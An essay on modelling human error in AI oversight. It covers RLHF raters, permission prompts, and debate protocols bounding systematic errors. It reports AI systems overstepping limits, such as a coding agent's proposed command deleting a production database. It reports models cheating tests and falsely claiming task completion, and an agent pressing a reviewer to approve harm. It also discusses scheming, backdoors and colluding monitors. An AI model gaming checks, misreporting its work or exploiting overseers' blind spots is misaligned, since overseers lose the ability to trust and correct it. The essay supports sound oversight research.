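# Attacker-side and victim-side models of human error in AI oversight

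## Two ways to model a failure of human oversight

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people rate, approve, audit or judge what an AI system produces or does. Oversight fails when they accept something they should have rejected, or reject something they should have accepted. Researchers can study these failures using two kinds of model. An attacker-side model describes which human errors an AI could find and use, and how far that would lower the quality of oversight. A victim-side model describes why and when overseers err at all, given their attention, beliefs, workload and incentives. ("Model" in these two phrases means an account of how something works; elsewhere it usually means an AI system.) Most researchers draw on both, but which one they start from affects the experiments they run and the remedies they propose.

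### A developer approves a harmful command

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs free online courses, describes using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second website. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Grigorev manages his servers with a tool called Terraform, which keeps a "state file" listing everything it controls. That file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began duplicating his whole setup, so he stopped it and had the agent delete the duplicates. Next he copied the real state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then proposed replacing the slow clean-up with a single command, "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev agreed, unaware that the file now described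 his live site. The command deleted his production database and its nightly backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

The attacker-side question is what an AI could do to get that approval. The proposal offered relief from a tedious job, and it came after a run of harmless deletions, when the developer's understanding of his own system was out of date. Nobody suggests that the agent arranged these conditions, and Grigorev does not blame it. But an AI that could arrange them, or that training had pushed towards such proposals, would get more approvals than it should.

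The victim-side question is why Grigorev agreed. He thought the state file was still empty, and he was partly focused on moving files between two machines. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and he still lists overconfidence in that skill as an unsolved problem. He had earlier switched off the agent's permission prompts, so he gave his approval in conversation without seeing a separate warning. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes him as later saying that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

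Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that staged something similar. The study put 1,053 paid testers through a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had little of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to justify, an automated check that replaces most human approvals. Even so, nobody had disguised the command, so the result can be explained without an attacker.

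### Who overseers are and where they work

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour creates risks. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. Grigorev had the control, since he could have said no, but he didn't know that the state file had changed.

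Overseers mainly either give ratings that developers use to train an AI or check what a trained system does once people are using it. A developer does the second kind of work at a permission prompt, as does a radiologist correcting an AI-written report. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers both the raters who supply training signals and the auditors who search a deployed system's activity for rare signs of trouble. A wrong approval at a permission prompt lets one action through, whereas a wrong rating enters the training data and, if raters repeat the mistake, can shape everything the AI does afterwards.

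Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train an AI on human ratings. As *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it, developers collect human evaluations of a set of the AI's outputs and train a second AI system, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations. They then adjust the original AI so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. The reward model is needed because people are too slow and expensive to score every output during training.

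RLHF assumes that raters can recognise good work. This assumption becomes less reliable as AI systems take on tasks beyond their raters' expertise, such as writing code that a rater cannot evaluate just by reading it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided, usually by reducing a hard judgement to easier ones or by giving the overseer an AI assistant.

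In debate, one such method, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge can pick the right answer without being able to work it out alone. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half. This imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges were weaker AI models standing in for people, which makes large experiments practical but leaves open whether human judges would err in the same cases.

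### Misses, false alarms and the overseer's error

An overseer can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving something harmful or incorrect, and a false alarm is rejecting something that was fine. Published names for these errors conflict. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a "false negative" is a dangerous action that gets through. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a person approves. Both are misses, but the names differ because Anthropic's engineers treat danger as the positive finding, while Wen and colleagues treat correctness as the positive finding.

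A compact notation comes from Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. R is the score that the overseer gives. R* is the score that a correct judgement would give, and in the cases that matter most nobody has access to it. The difference, R − R*, is the overseer's error. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the error can take three values:

| | The output is good (R* = 1) | The output is bad (R* = 0) |
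|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves (R = 1) | Correct, error 0 | Miss, error +1 |
| Overseer rejects (R = 0) | False alarm, error −1 | Correct, error 0 |

Grigorev's approval is in the top right cell. Attacker-side research is interesting in large part because a capable AI could learn to predict R − R*.

Researchers generally can't obtain R*, but they can approximate it in the laboratory by choosing tasks with checkable answers or by paying experts to work without a time limit. Wen and colleagues also split R into the rating a hurried person gives and the score the reward model assigns in imitation of that person. The split matters because an AI can exploit a quirk of the reward model with text that any human would reject on sight. That is a training problem but not a full oversight failure, which requires the human rating to be wrong too.

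Approval rates alone are weak evidence of how well people oversee an AI. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if one command in fifty were dangerous. The experiment with the 1,053 testers is more informative because everyone faced a command known to be bad, which gives a miss rate of 86.4%. But it gives no false alarm rate, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored perfectly.

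The two errors also trade off, as Anthropic's automated approver illustrates. Its fast first filter blocked 8.5% of a large sample of harmless real actions and let through 6.6% of a set of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second check on whatever the filter flagged cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates an overseer's skill from their readiness to object.

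### Random and systematic error

Suppose 25 developers independently judge the same command, each with a 70% chance of being right. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, because their errors are random and mostly cancel. Now suppose the command destroys data but has a reassuring name, which leads each developer to approve it with 70% probability. The majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding developers will make the vote worse. This second kind of error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on the same kind of case, so repeating the judgement does not average it out.

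The same holds for numerical ratings. Write each rater's score as R* + b + e, where b is a bias that all raters share on this kind of case and e is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

More raters shrink the σ²/n term towards zero and leave b² exactly where it was.

How much of the error in real ratings is shared between raters is an empirical question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that raters' inconsistencies follow the framing of the prompt and the type of content, and that they are biased towards permissive judgements of harm. It uses this evidence to dispute the common view that the inconsistencies are minor deviations that disappear at scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a related argument about the condition raters are in when they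 judge. Raters who share working conditions can share the resulting bias, and a reward model trained on their ratings will probably absorb it. Training would then reward the AI for whatever the bias favoured. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that unclear instructions to raters may also introduce systematic bias, as well as lowering the quality of feedback.

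The distinction also applies to scalable oversight. A debate ends in questions that a human must answer, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models that human's answers as partly random. Asking the same question several times is enough to correct for random errors. If the human is reliably wrong about a question, the only way to avoid the error is to reach the conclusion through different questions.

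### Three situations that look alike

When an overseer approves something harmful, the record shows an error of +1 whatever the cause. At least three different situations can produce that record, and discussions of AI oversight often treat them as the same.

Sometimes nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action, and two of them involve no deception. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user wanted in order to finish the job, or it may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. The case of Grigorev's database also involved no deception.

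Training can also reward misleading output without any intent to mislead. An answer that raters wrongly approve earns the same reward as one they rightly approve, so RLHF strengthens the habits behind both. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", meaning that ordinary training produced misleading answers that the developers did not intend. The term leaves open what, if anything, the AI itself is aiming at. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that do safety research. It sets deliberate sabotage aside and argues that optimisation pressure, the push towards whatever earns approval, would still concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

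Finally, an AI may mislead on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Anthropic's list of four reasons also includes a misaligned agent with its own goal, although the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The remaining reason is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. This is a mixed case because the attack is deliberate but the purpose is human.

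Separating these situations matters in practice. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that uses an AI's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Many earlier experiments induced deception by hand, for example by instructing a model to deceive, and their results may not apply to deception that nobody asked for.

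Victim-side models apply to all of these situations, while attacker-side models are most useful where training or intent steers an AI towards human errors. Even when an AI exploits an error, a person still makes it, and it has causes in that person's attention or beliefs.

### What the literature calls them

"Attacker-side" and "victim-side" are labels that few of the researchers would apply to their own work. An attacker here need not be hostile, or even have intentions. UK AISI writes of "systematic human error" and traces it to limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Anthropic's recommendations use the phrase "systematic, exploitable errors", which emphasizes what an AI could do with them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which the judge is itself an AI, uses a third term, "judge hacking", to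 mean winning the judge's approval by using the judge's errors instead of being right.

The contrast is older than these phrases. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) distinguished judges who are "imperfect in predictable ways" from judges in whom a debater might find a "bug". On the human side, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* proposed running debates with people in all the roles, so that researchers could study how judges reason without waiting for better AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues have since named five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Some work uses both vocabularies. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues start from the biases of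 human evaluators and ask what systematic errors those biases cause in scalable oversight.

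## The case for modelling the attacker

Training rewards an AI for raising R, the overseer's score, whether the increase comes from better work or from a larger overseer error, R − R*. On easy tasks, good work is usually the simplest way to get a high score. At the edge of an AI's abilities, exploiting the overseer's mistakes may be easier, especially for a model that can predict R − R*. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher, learns which answers earn high grades, and gives those answers despite knowing they are flawed.

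If training works this way, the average error rate of overseers is a poor guide to safety. That rate depends on which outputs were sampled, and training shifts the mix towards outputs that overseers get wrong.

This can happen even if the AI doesn't understand people. Suppose an overseer rejects 99% of bad answers to a hard question, and the AI cannot produce a good one. If the AI tries 200 different bad answers, and the overseer's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training then reinforces whatever got through. An AI that can predict the overseer's mistakes needs far fewer attempts.

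Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures are better evidence that the models tend to pursue apparent success than that they are good at fooling people. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

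Neural networks cope well with bad labels, but only while the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under that condition, networks have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Where overseers share a systematic error, the most common label is the wrong one, and a capable network will learn it.

The same problem arises when the overseer is an AI. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the episodes where the monitored AI behaves maliciously, because that AI has subverted the monitor or is colluding with it. A monitor that catches 99% of bad behaviour in tests could then miss most of the cases that matter. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 evaluation in which an agent, without being instructed to deceive anyone, pressed a real human reviewer to approve something harmful. The reviewer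 caught the problem and refused.

### Chance faults and opponents

Security engineers have long faced a similar problem. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which fails by chance, with Satan's computer, which is under an opponent's control and gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

Their subject was cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol can be hard to get right even if it contains only two to five messages. One published protocol had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, had one that lasted 17. Ordinary testing is little help with such flaws, because they cause trouble only when somebody goes looking for them.

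One of Britain's largest banks wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could work offline, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Accidental damage to a card would almost never produce that combination, so the bank could have studied card faults for years without finding the flaw.

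Redundancy is also less reliable against an opponent. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But an AI that can predict what both reviewers will miss can send them those outputs, raising the rate above 1%.

Anderson and Needham also report that, in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of actual security failures came from opportunists who exploited design and management blunders, while head-on attacks on the encryption were rare. This complicates the attacker-side view, because someone modelling an attacker then needs to know which blunders people ordinarily make. Even so, Anderson and Needham thought that designing for Satan's computer might teach engineers how to handle Murphy's. They advised designers above all to be explicit about their assumptions and goals. In human oversight, designers most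 need to state their assumptions about how often people are wrong, and on which questions.

### A debate that tolerates some wrong answers

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI tries to state that assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from May 2025. It builds on the mathematical theory of debate, which treats a hard question as the top of a tree. The question splits repeatedly into smaller ones until those at the bottom are simple enough for a person to answer. An ideal procedure, called M, would put all the bottom questions to people and combine their answers. Running M would take far too much work, so debate is used as a shortcut in which the debaters explore only part of the tree. Debate is only as safe as M, so M has to reach a safe answer despite human mistakes.

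Irving represents the human as an oracle, H. An oracle here is just a function that takes a question and returns an answer, which may be partly random. M can put questions to H but cannot look inside it, so it would have to cope with both random and systematic errors through its choice of questions alone. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask. He starts instead from a weaker procedure, which would be safe if people made no errors or perhaps only random ones, and adds an assumption:

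H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ is how often each question comes up, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Nobody has to know which questions people get wrong. Where researchers do know, Irving hopes they can deal with those errors by other means.

He then changes the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a rule F that marks some of the possible questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The only limit is on how much he marks:

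Pr(F(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Suppose that Alice's statement is false but she has found questions on which people err in her favour. By assumption, those questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Bob can mark them all and substitute the right answers, which makes her argument fail. Bob may also be dishonest and replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice has to find an argument that survives any set of changes within his limit. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing strategy. In that equilibrium, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

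The rule reduces misses but produces more false alarms, because some true statements lose. If Alice relies on a proof with ten steps, all of them necessary, Bob can defeat it by overwriting one answer. If she instead relies on a majority of 31 independent studies, and 26 of them support her, Bob has to overwrite 11.

This is almost purely attacker-side modelling. Irving sets a limit on how often people err, without asking why they do, and assumes that the errors fall wherever they would do the most damage.

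### Which questions reach the judge

Irving notes that he has not yet specified μ in the protocol. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the mix of questions that people would ordinarily receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the mix they receive once the debaters have learned to play well.

An attacker can raise the error rate far above its average over all questions. Suppose people would err on 1% of a million possible questions, or 10,000. A researcher who draws 1,000 questions at random will see about 10 errors. Now suppose that trained debaters steer 600 of the next 1,000 questions into the 10,000 that people get wrong. The error rate on those 1,000 questions is 60%, even though people are as careful as before and ε, measured over the million questions, is still 1%.

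More generally, if training makes no question more than k times as common as it was in the natural distribution, then the error rate on the induced distribution is at most

k × ε.

In the example, k is 60, assuming that the debaters use all the bad questions about equally. If k reached 100, people could be wrong every time even with an ε of 1%. Studying overseers alone can give an estimate of ε but not of k, which depends on the AI and its training. This is probably the best argument for modelling the attacker.

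The choice of distribution also determines how much Bob can correct. If his limit applies to the natural distribution, he can mark all 10,000 bad questions, including the 600 that come up, and the guarantee holds. But enforcing that limit requires knowing the natural distribution, and Irving notes that we may not know it. Researchers can always infer the induced distribution from the behaviour of the trained debaters, but a 1% limit on that distribution would let Bob overwrite only about 10 of every 1,000 answers, when 600 are wrong. The assumption that people err on at most 1% of questions would then be false, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Raising ε to 60% would formally restore the guarantee, but Alice could then prove almost nothing.

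### Making the rule computable

Even if researchers knew μ, Bob could not follow the rule as written. F lists every possible question as marked or unmarked, which makes it too large for any debate. Irving solves this by replacing the list with a copy of Bob.

Once the debaters have the question, the protocol takes a snapshot of Bob's internal state, a copy that Irving calls Cliff. To find out whether a question is marked, the protocol queries Cliff on whether to reject it, then resets him to the snapshot so that earlier queries cannot affect later ones. To check that Cliff keeps to the limit, it samples questions from μ and counts how many he rejects. If ε is 1%, he should reject no more than about 10 in 1,000. The debate then goes ahead, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects. Alice and Bob continue from a point after the snapshot, so they know what Cliff will do.

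Cliff's task is difficult because he has to recognise in advance which questions human error could matter on. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how to do this. Different branches can lead to the same questions, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance between the branches.

### When the debaters have limits

Irving's equilibrium assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob's computing power is limited, he can mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so he will miss some human errors if they are scattered without much pattern. An equally limited Alice might have trouble finding them too, but she needs only enough to support one false argument, while Bob has to cover every error she might use. Irving suspects that something meaningful can still be proved in this case, though he isn't confident.

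When debaters have limited computation, a dishonest one can also use an obfuscated argument, a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Under older debate rules, this could keep the dishonest debater from losing. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for their answers instead of having to find the flaw. The protocol uses human judgement only in the final round.

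*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protocol guarantees honesty only on average over a distribution of questions, and proposes one that works question by question. In this version, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can choose one of her claims to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, and that the conclusion is true if a majority do. If the conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cites, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by examining a cited paper at random. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one error would reverse the result, so Bob can show that the argument is too sensitive and Alice loses.

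Li and colleagues write ρ for the sensitivity of an argument. In the two-thirds example ρ is 4, which corresponds to Bob's one in four chance. If the argument has d levels, a single debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so the protocol has to run many times, but that can still take far less work than checking every claim.

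Their proofs treat the human's answer at the bottom of the tree as correct by definition, so they do not solve the problem of human error, but the limit on sensitivity gives some protection against it. By the same arithmetic, human errors that cover less than 1 in 1,024 of the final questions, weighted by how often Bob would pick them, cannot reverse a five-level argument. Errors that cover more might reverse it, and a trained debater could steer the argument towards them. Li and colleagues also describe work from July 2026 by Chen, Kalai and Xi, in which a single AI proves its answer without an opponent. One of the constructions in that work also sets a condition on the amount of error, because it requires the computation to withstand the corruption of a small fraction of the oracle's answers.

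Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. They doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but leave open whether a less complete understanding would be enough.

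### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument has four parts: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play means that the agent is mostly honest, continued training keeps it that way during use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

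Whether good play leads to honesty depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues have to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually judge in the debates (the induced distribution). They expect random errors to average out over training, so they only need to bound systematic ones. In practice an AI would simulate the human judges, so the bound has to cover both how far people's judgments depart from reality and how far the simulation departs from those judgments.

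Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judgement in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, though the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers can look for familiar biases, but people may also have unidentified ones. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be. To make the task easier, the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and keeps to technical AI research, where Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased. They still consider good human input one of the most challenging parts of the case.

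For the errors that remain, they model only the attacker. They have no good way to tell where human judgement fails, so they assume every remaining error has the worst possible outcome, as if the agent were a maximally competent adversary. Safety then depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause unacceptable harm. An agent that goes wrong in 1% of 500 actions will take about 5 bad ones. That may be tolerable if serious sabotage requires 50, but not if it requires 3.

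This accounting still depends on the bound on human error. For instance, before anyone uses a paper the agent has written, a checking system debates it several times, and it must pass every debate. A false claim could still pass them all if it falls in a blind spot that all the judges share.

Buhl and colleagues do not think that current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. A year later, three of them co-wrote the four-author paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which raises a further doubt. Existing protocols rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct judgement on each small question. In safety research, some of these questions remain hard, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree. Researchers in most fields can correct such misjudgements later, but in safety research an overly optimistic assessment could lead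 a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment under Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no source of correct answers to check people's answers against.

Irving's first reply is that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which researchers can use to estimate ε if they also know μ. He concedes that knowing μ is hard. This method would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but it would miss any error that the careful team shares. His second suggestion is to set ε by what is competitive instead of by what is safe, raising it until the system stops making progress on the task and then lowering it a little. Irving says this option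 "isn't amazing". It would find the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, but people's actual error rate could still be higher.

Dai also offered an analogy with a pessimistic conclusion, though he was unsure how relevant it was. In the analogy, the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops, but she cannot prove it herself. Bob can overwrite all the oracle's answers that bear on that program, because they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all possible programs. This leaves Alice with nothing on which to base an argument.

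The same thing can happen with the million questions. An ε of 1% lets Bob overwrite answers to 10,000 of them. If Alice's argument concerns a narrow topic and rests on 200 questions, he can overwrite every one, so she loses even when she is right. Dai asked whether Bob can choose his rule after seeing the main question. In the snapshot version he can, because the protocol copies him after the question is set. Irving replied only about measuring ε. The analogy may be too harsh, because knowledge about one topic often bears on others, so Alice could sometimes build her case on general questions that make up more of μ than Bob is allowed to overwrite. Nobody in the exchange worked out how often that would be possible.

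The protocol doesn't have to explain human error, but its assumption about ε is still a claim about people. Irving acknowledges this, writing that defining ε "couples cognitive science and theory". Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that the theory needs a much more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and their error rate also depends on their skill and the difficulty of the task. Some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce very predictable ones. A worst-case protocol can ignore these causes as long as its value of ε holds under judges' real working conditions. A value measured on rested volunteers with no deadline might not hold for a judge at the end of a long shift.

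## The case for modelling the overseer

Nobody set out to mislead Grigorev or disguised the command that most of the 1,053 testers approved. Researchers who model the overseer treat cases like these as typical. People make mistakes before any AI learns to exploit them, so researchers can measure those mistakes without waiting for an AI that can find new ones. If an experiment also reveals the cause of a mistake, it shows what to change. The limit ε in the debate protocol bounds how often people are wrong but doesn't show how to reduce their errors.

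### Testing judges before the AI is ready

Irving made this case in 2019, six years before his post on systematic human errors. *AI safety needs social scientists*, which he and Amanda Askell wrote at OpenAI, starts from the premise that an AI trained on human answers depends on the quality of those answers. That quality depends on human reasoning, emotion and bias, so experiments on machines alone cannot determine it.

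Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge who changes their mind once a debater points out the bias could reach fair verdicts, while a judge who welcomes misleading evidence and resists correction could become more biased. If so, debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it. They called the threshold only an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above it.

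In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the non-expert judge believed the expert who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two informal debates prove little, but they illustrate the method. The researchers found out why the first judge was wrong, and this suggested letting judges ask questions.

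Irving and Askell took Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as the model for a larger programme. Tetlock found that some amateurs consistently outperformed many professionals and that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train unusually good judges in the same way. Researchers would also need to know whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, since debate is meant for questions on which nobody can check the judge's verdict.

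They thought one feature made the problem easier than most social science. A psychologist usually wants to know how people behave in everyday life, whereas an AI developer only needs good judgements and can change the conditions to get them. Developers can train judges, stop using poor ones, and prevent an AI from answering the kinds of question that people judge badly.

### The British research agenda

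Many of the questions in UK AISI's cognitive science agenda come from that paper. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched on 30 July 2025, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AISI, 2025).

The part called "Systematic human error" describes a case where an AI model knows more about a task than the people rating its work. Someone could in principle establish the work's true quality, for example from its consequences, even if the raters cannot see it at the time. Raters state which outputs they prefer, sometimes with a level of confidence, and may have help from other AI systems that are also less expert than the model. Developers then use the ratings to train the model. UK AISI treats this as a mechanism design problem, which here means finding rules for collecting and combining judgements that produce a good model even though the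 raters are fallible.

Giving more weight to confident ratings can make the combined judgement better or worse. Suppose two raters wrongly prefer a flawed program, each with 55% confidence, and a third correctly prefers a sound one with 95% confidence. A majority vote picks the flawed program. If the raters' confidence is accurate and their errors are independent, each vote should be weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that it is correct, which gives the flawed program a total of 0.4 and the sound one 2.9. But in another case, a flawed program may look polished enough to win over the confident rater, and the same weighting would then let that rater overrule two correct ones. Researchers therefore need to know whether confidence tracks accuracy on the outputs that a trained model produces. They could also give less weight to raters whose confidence has been a poor guide in the past.

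As described earlier, pooling many ratings cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones. Discussion might do more, because a rater who has noticed a flaw can point it out to the others. UK AISI notes that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy, and asks whether letting raters talk before they rate improves the trained model. Discussion could presumably also spread one rater's confident mistake to the rest.

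The agenda also asks whether raters should have more time, given that slower rating means less training data. In the earlier formula, the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is b² + σ²/n. With a shared bias b of 0.3, a variance σ² of 1 and 100 ratings, the error is 0.10. Doubling the time per rating reduces the number of ratings to 50. If the extra time leaves the bias unchanged, the error rises to 0.11, but if it cuts the bias to 0.2, the error falls to 0.06. More time is therefore worthwhile when haste causes the bias. The best policy may also vary by case, since very easy and very hard choices both deserve a quick decision, and UK AISI asks whether people judging AI outputs divide their time this way.

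Raters with AI assistants may ignore good advice or follow bad advice uncritically. How much they should rely on an assistant depends on how accurate it is. If a rater is right 70% of the time and the assistant 80%, a rater who always defers will be right 80% of the time. To do better, the rater has to recognise when the assistant is wrong.

Other questions in the agenda concern what raters can learn from the model itself. Non-experts can partly judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness, and UK AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A signal in the wording would be fragile, because training could teach a model to imitate it, but UK AISI also suggests looking for signals inside the model. It also asks whether raters judge better when they can question the model, and which questions help most.

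These questions are mostly open. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that psychologists have spent decades documenting how irrelevant alternatives and arbitrary starting numbers distort people's choices, but have rarely applied those findings to judgements of open-ended text.

### Blaming the person or examining the system

Researchers can study why people err without blaming them, although such research can sound like blame. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished a "person approach" to accidents from the "system approach" he preferred. The person approach attributes accidents to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of whoever was doing the job, and managers who take it respond with warnings, retraining and discipline. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best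 organisations, so investigators ask what made the mistake easy to make and why the defences against it failed.

Reason made two arguments for preferring the system approach. The best people often make the worst mistakes, and the same circumstances tend to provoke similar mistakes whoever is involved, so replacing the person will not remove an error that circumstances produce. In aviation maintenance, for instance, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless.

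He also distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that earlier decisions leave in a system. Grigorev's approval was an active failure. The latent conditions included a state file kept on a single laptop, permission prompts he had switched off, and backups that the same command could delete. The exact mistake would have been hard to predict, but an engineer could have found and fixed all three conditions beforehand.

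Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The model fits accidents better than attacks, because optimisation pressure could line up the holes more often than chance would. Closing holes still helps because it leaves fewer ways through.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

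Reason lists fatigue, time pressure and inexperience among the conditions that provoke errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents, as companies now design and deploy them, create such conditions. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

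The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking results and anticipating harm. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than the user can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer" because these shortcuts, though they save effort, give developers less practice at the analysis that oversight requires. Their skills decline over time, and people who are new to a task may never acquire them.

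Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent has done well, and may train on it. A tired user approves explanations because they are fluent, so training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users then check less carefully. If the loop exists, victim-side research matters even to someone who only worries about attackers, because the overseer's fatigue would determine what the AI learns to exploit.

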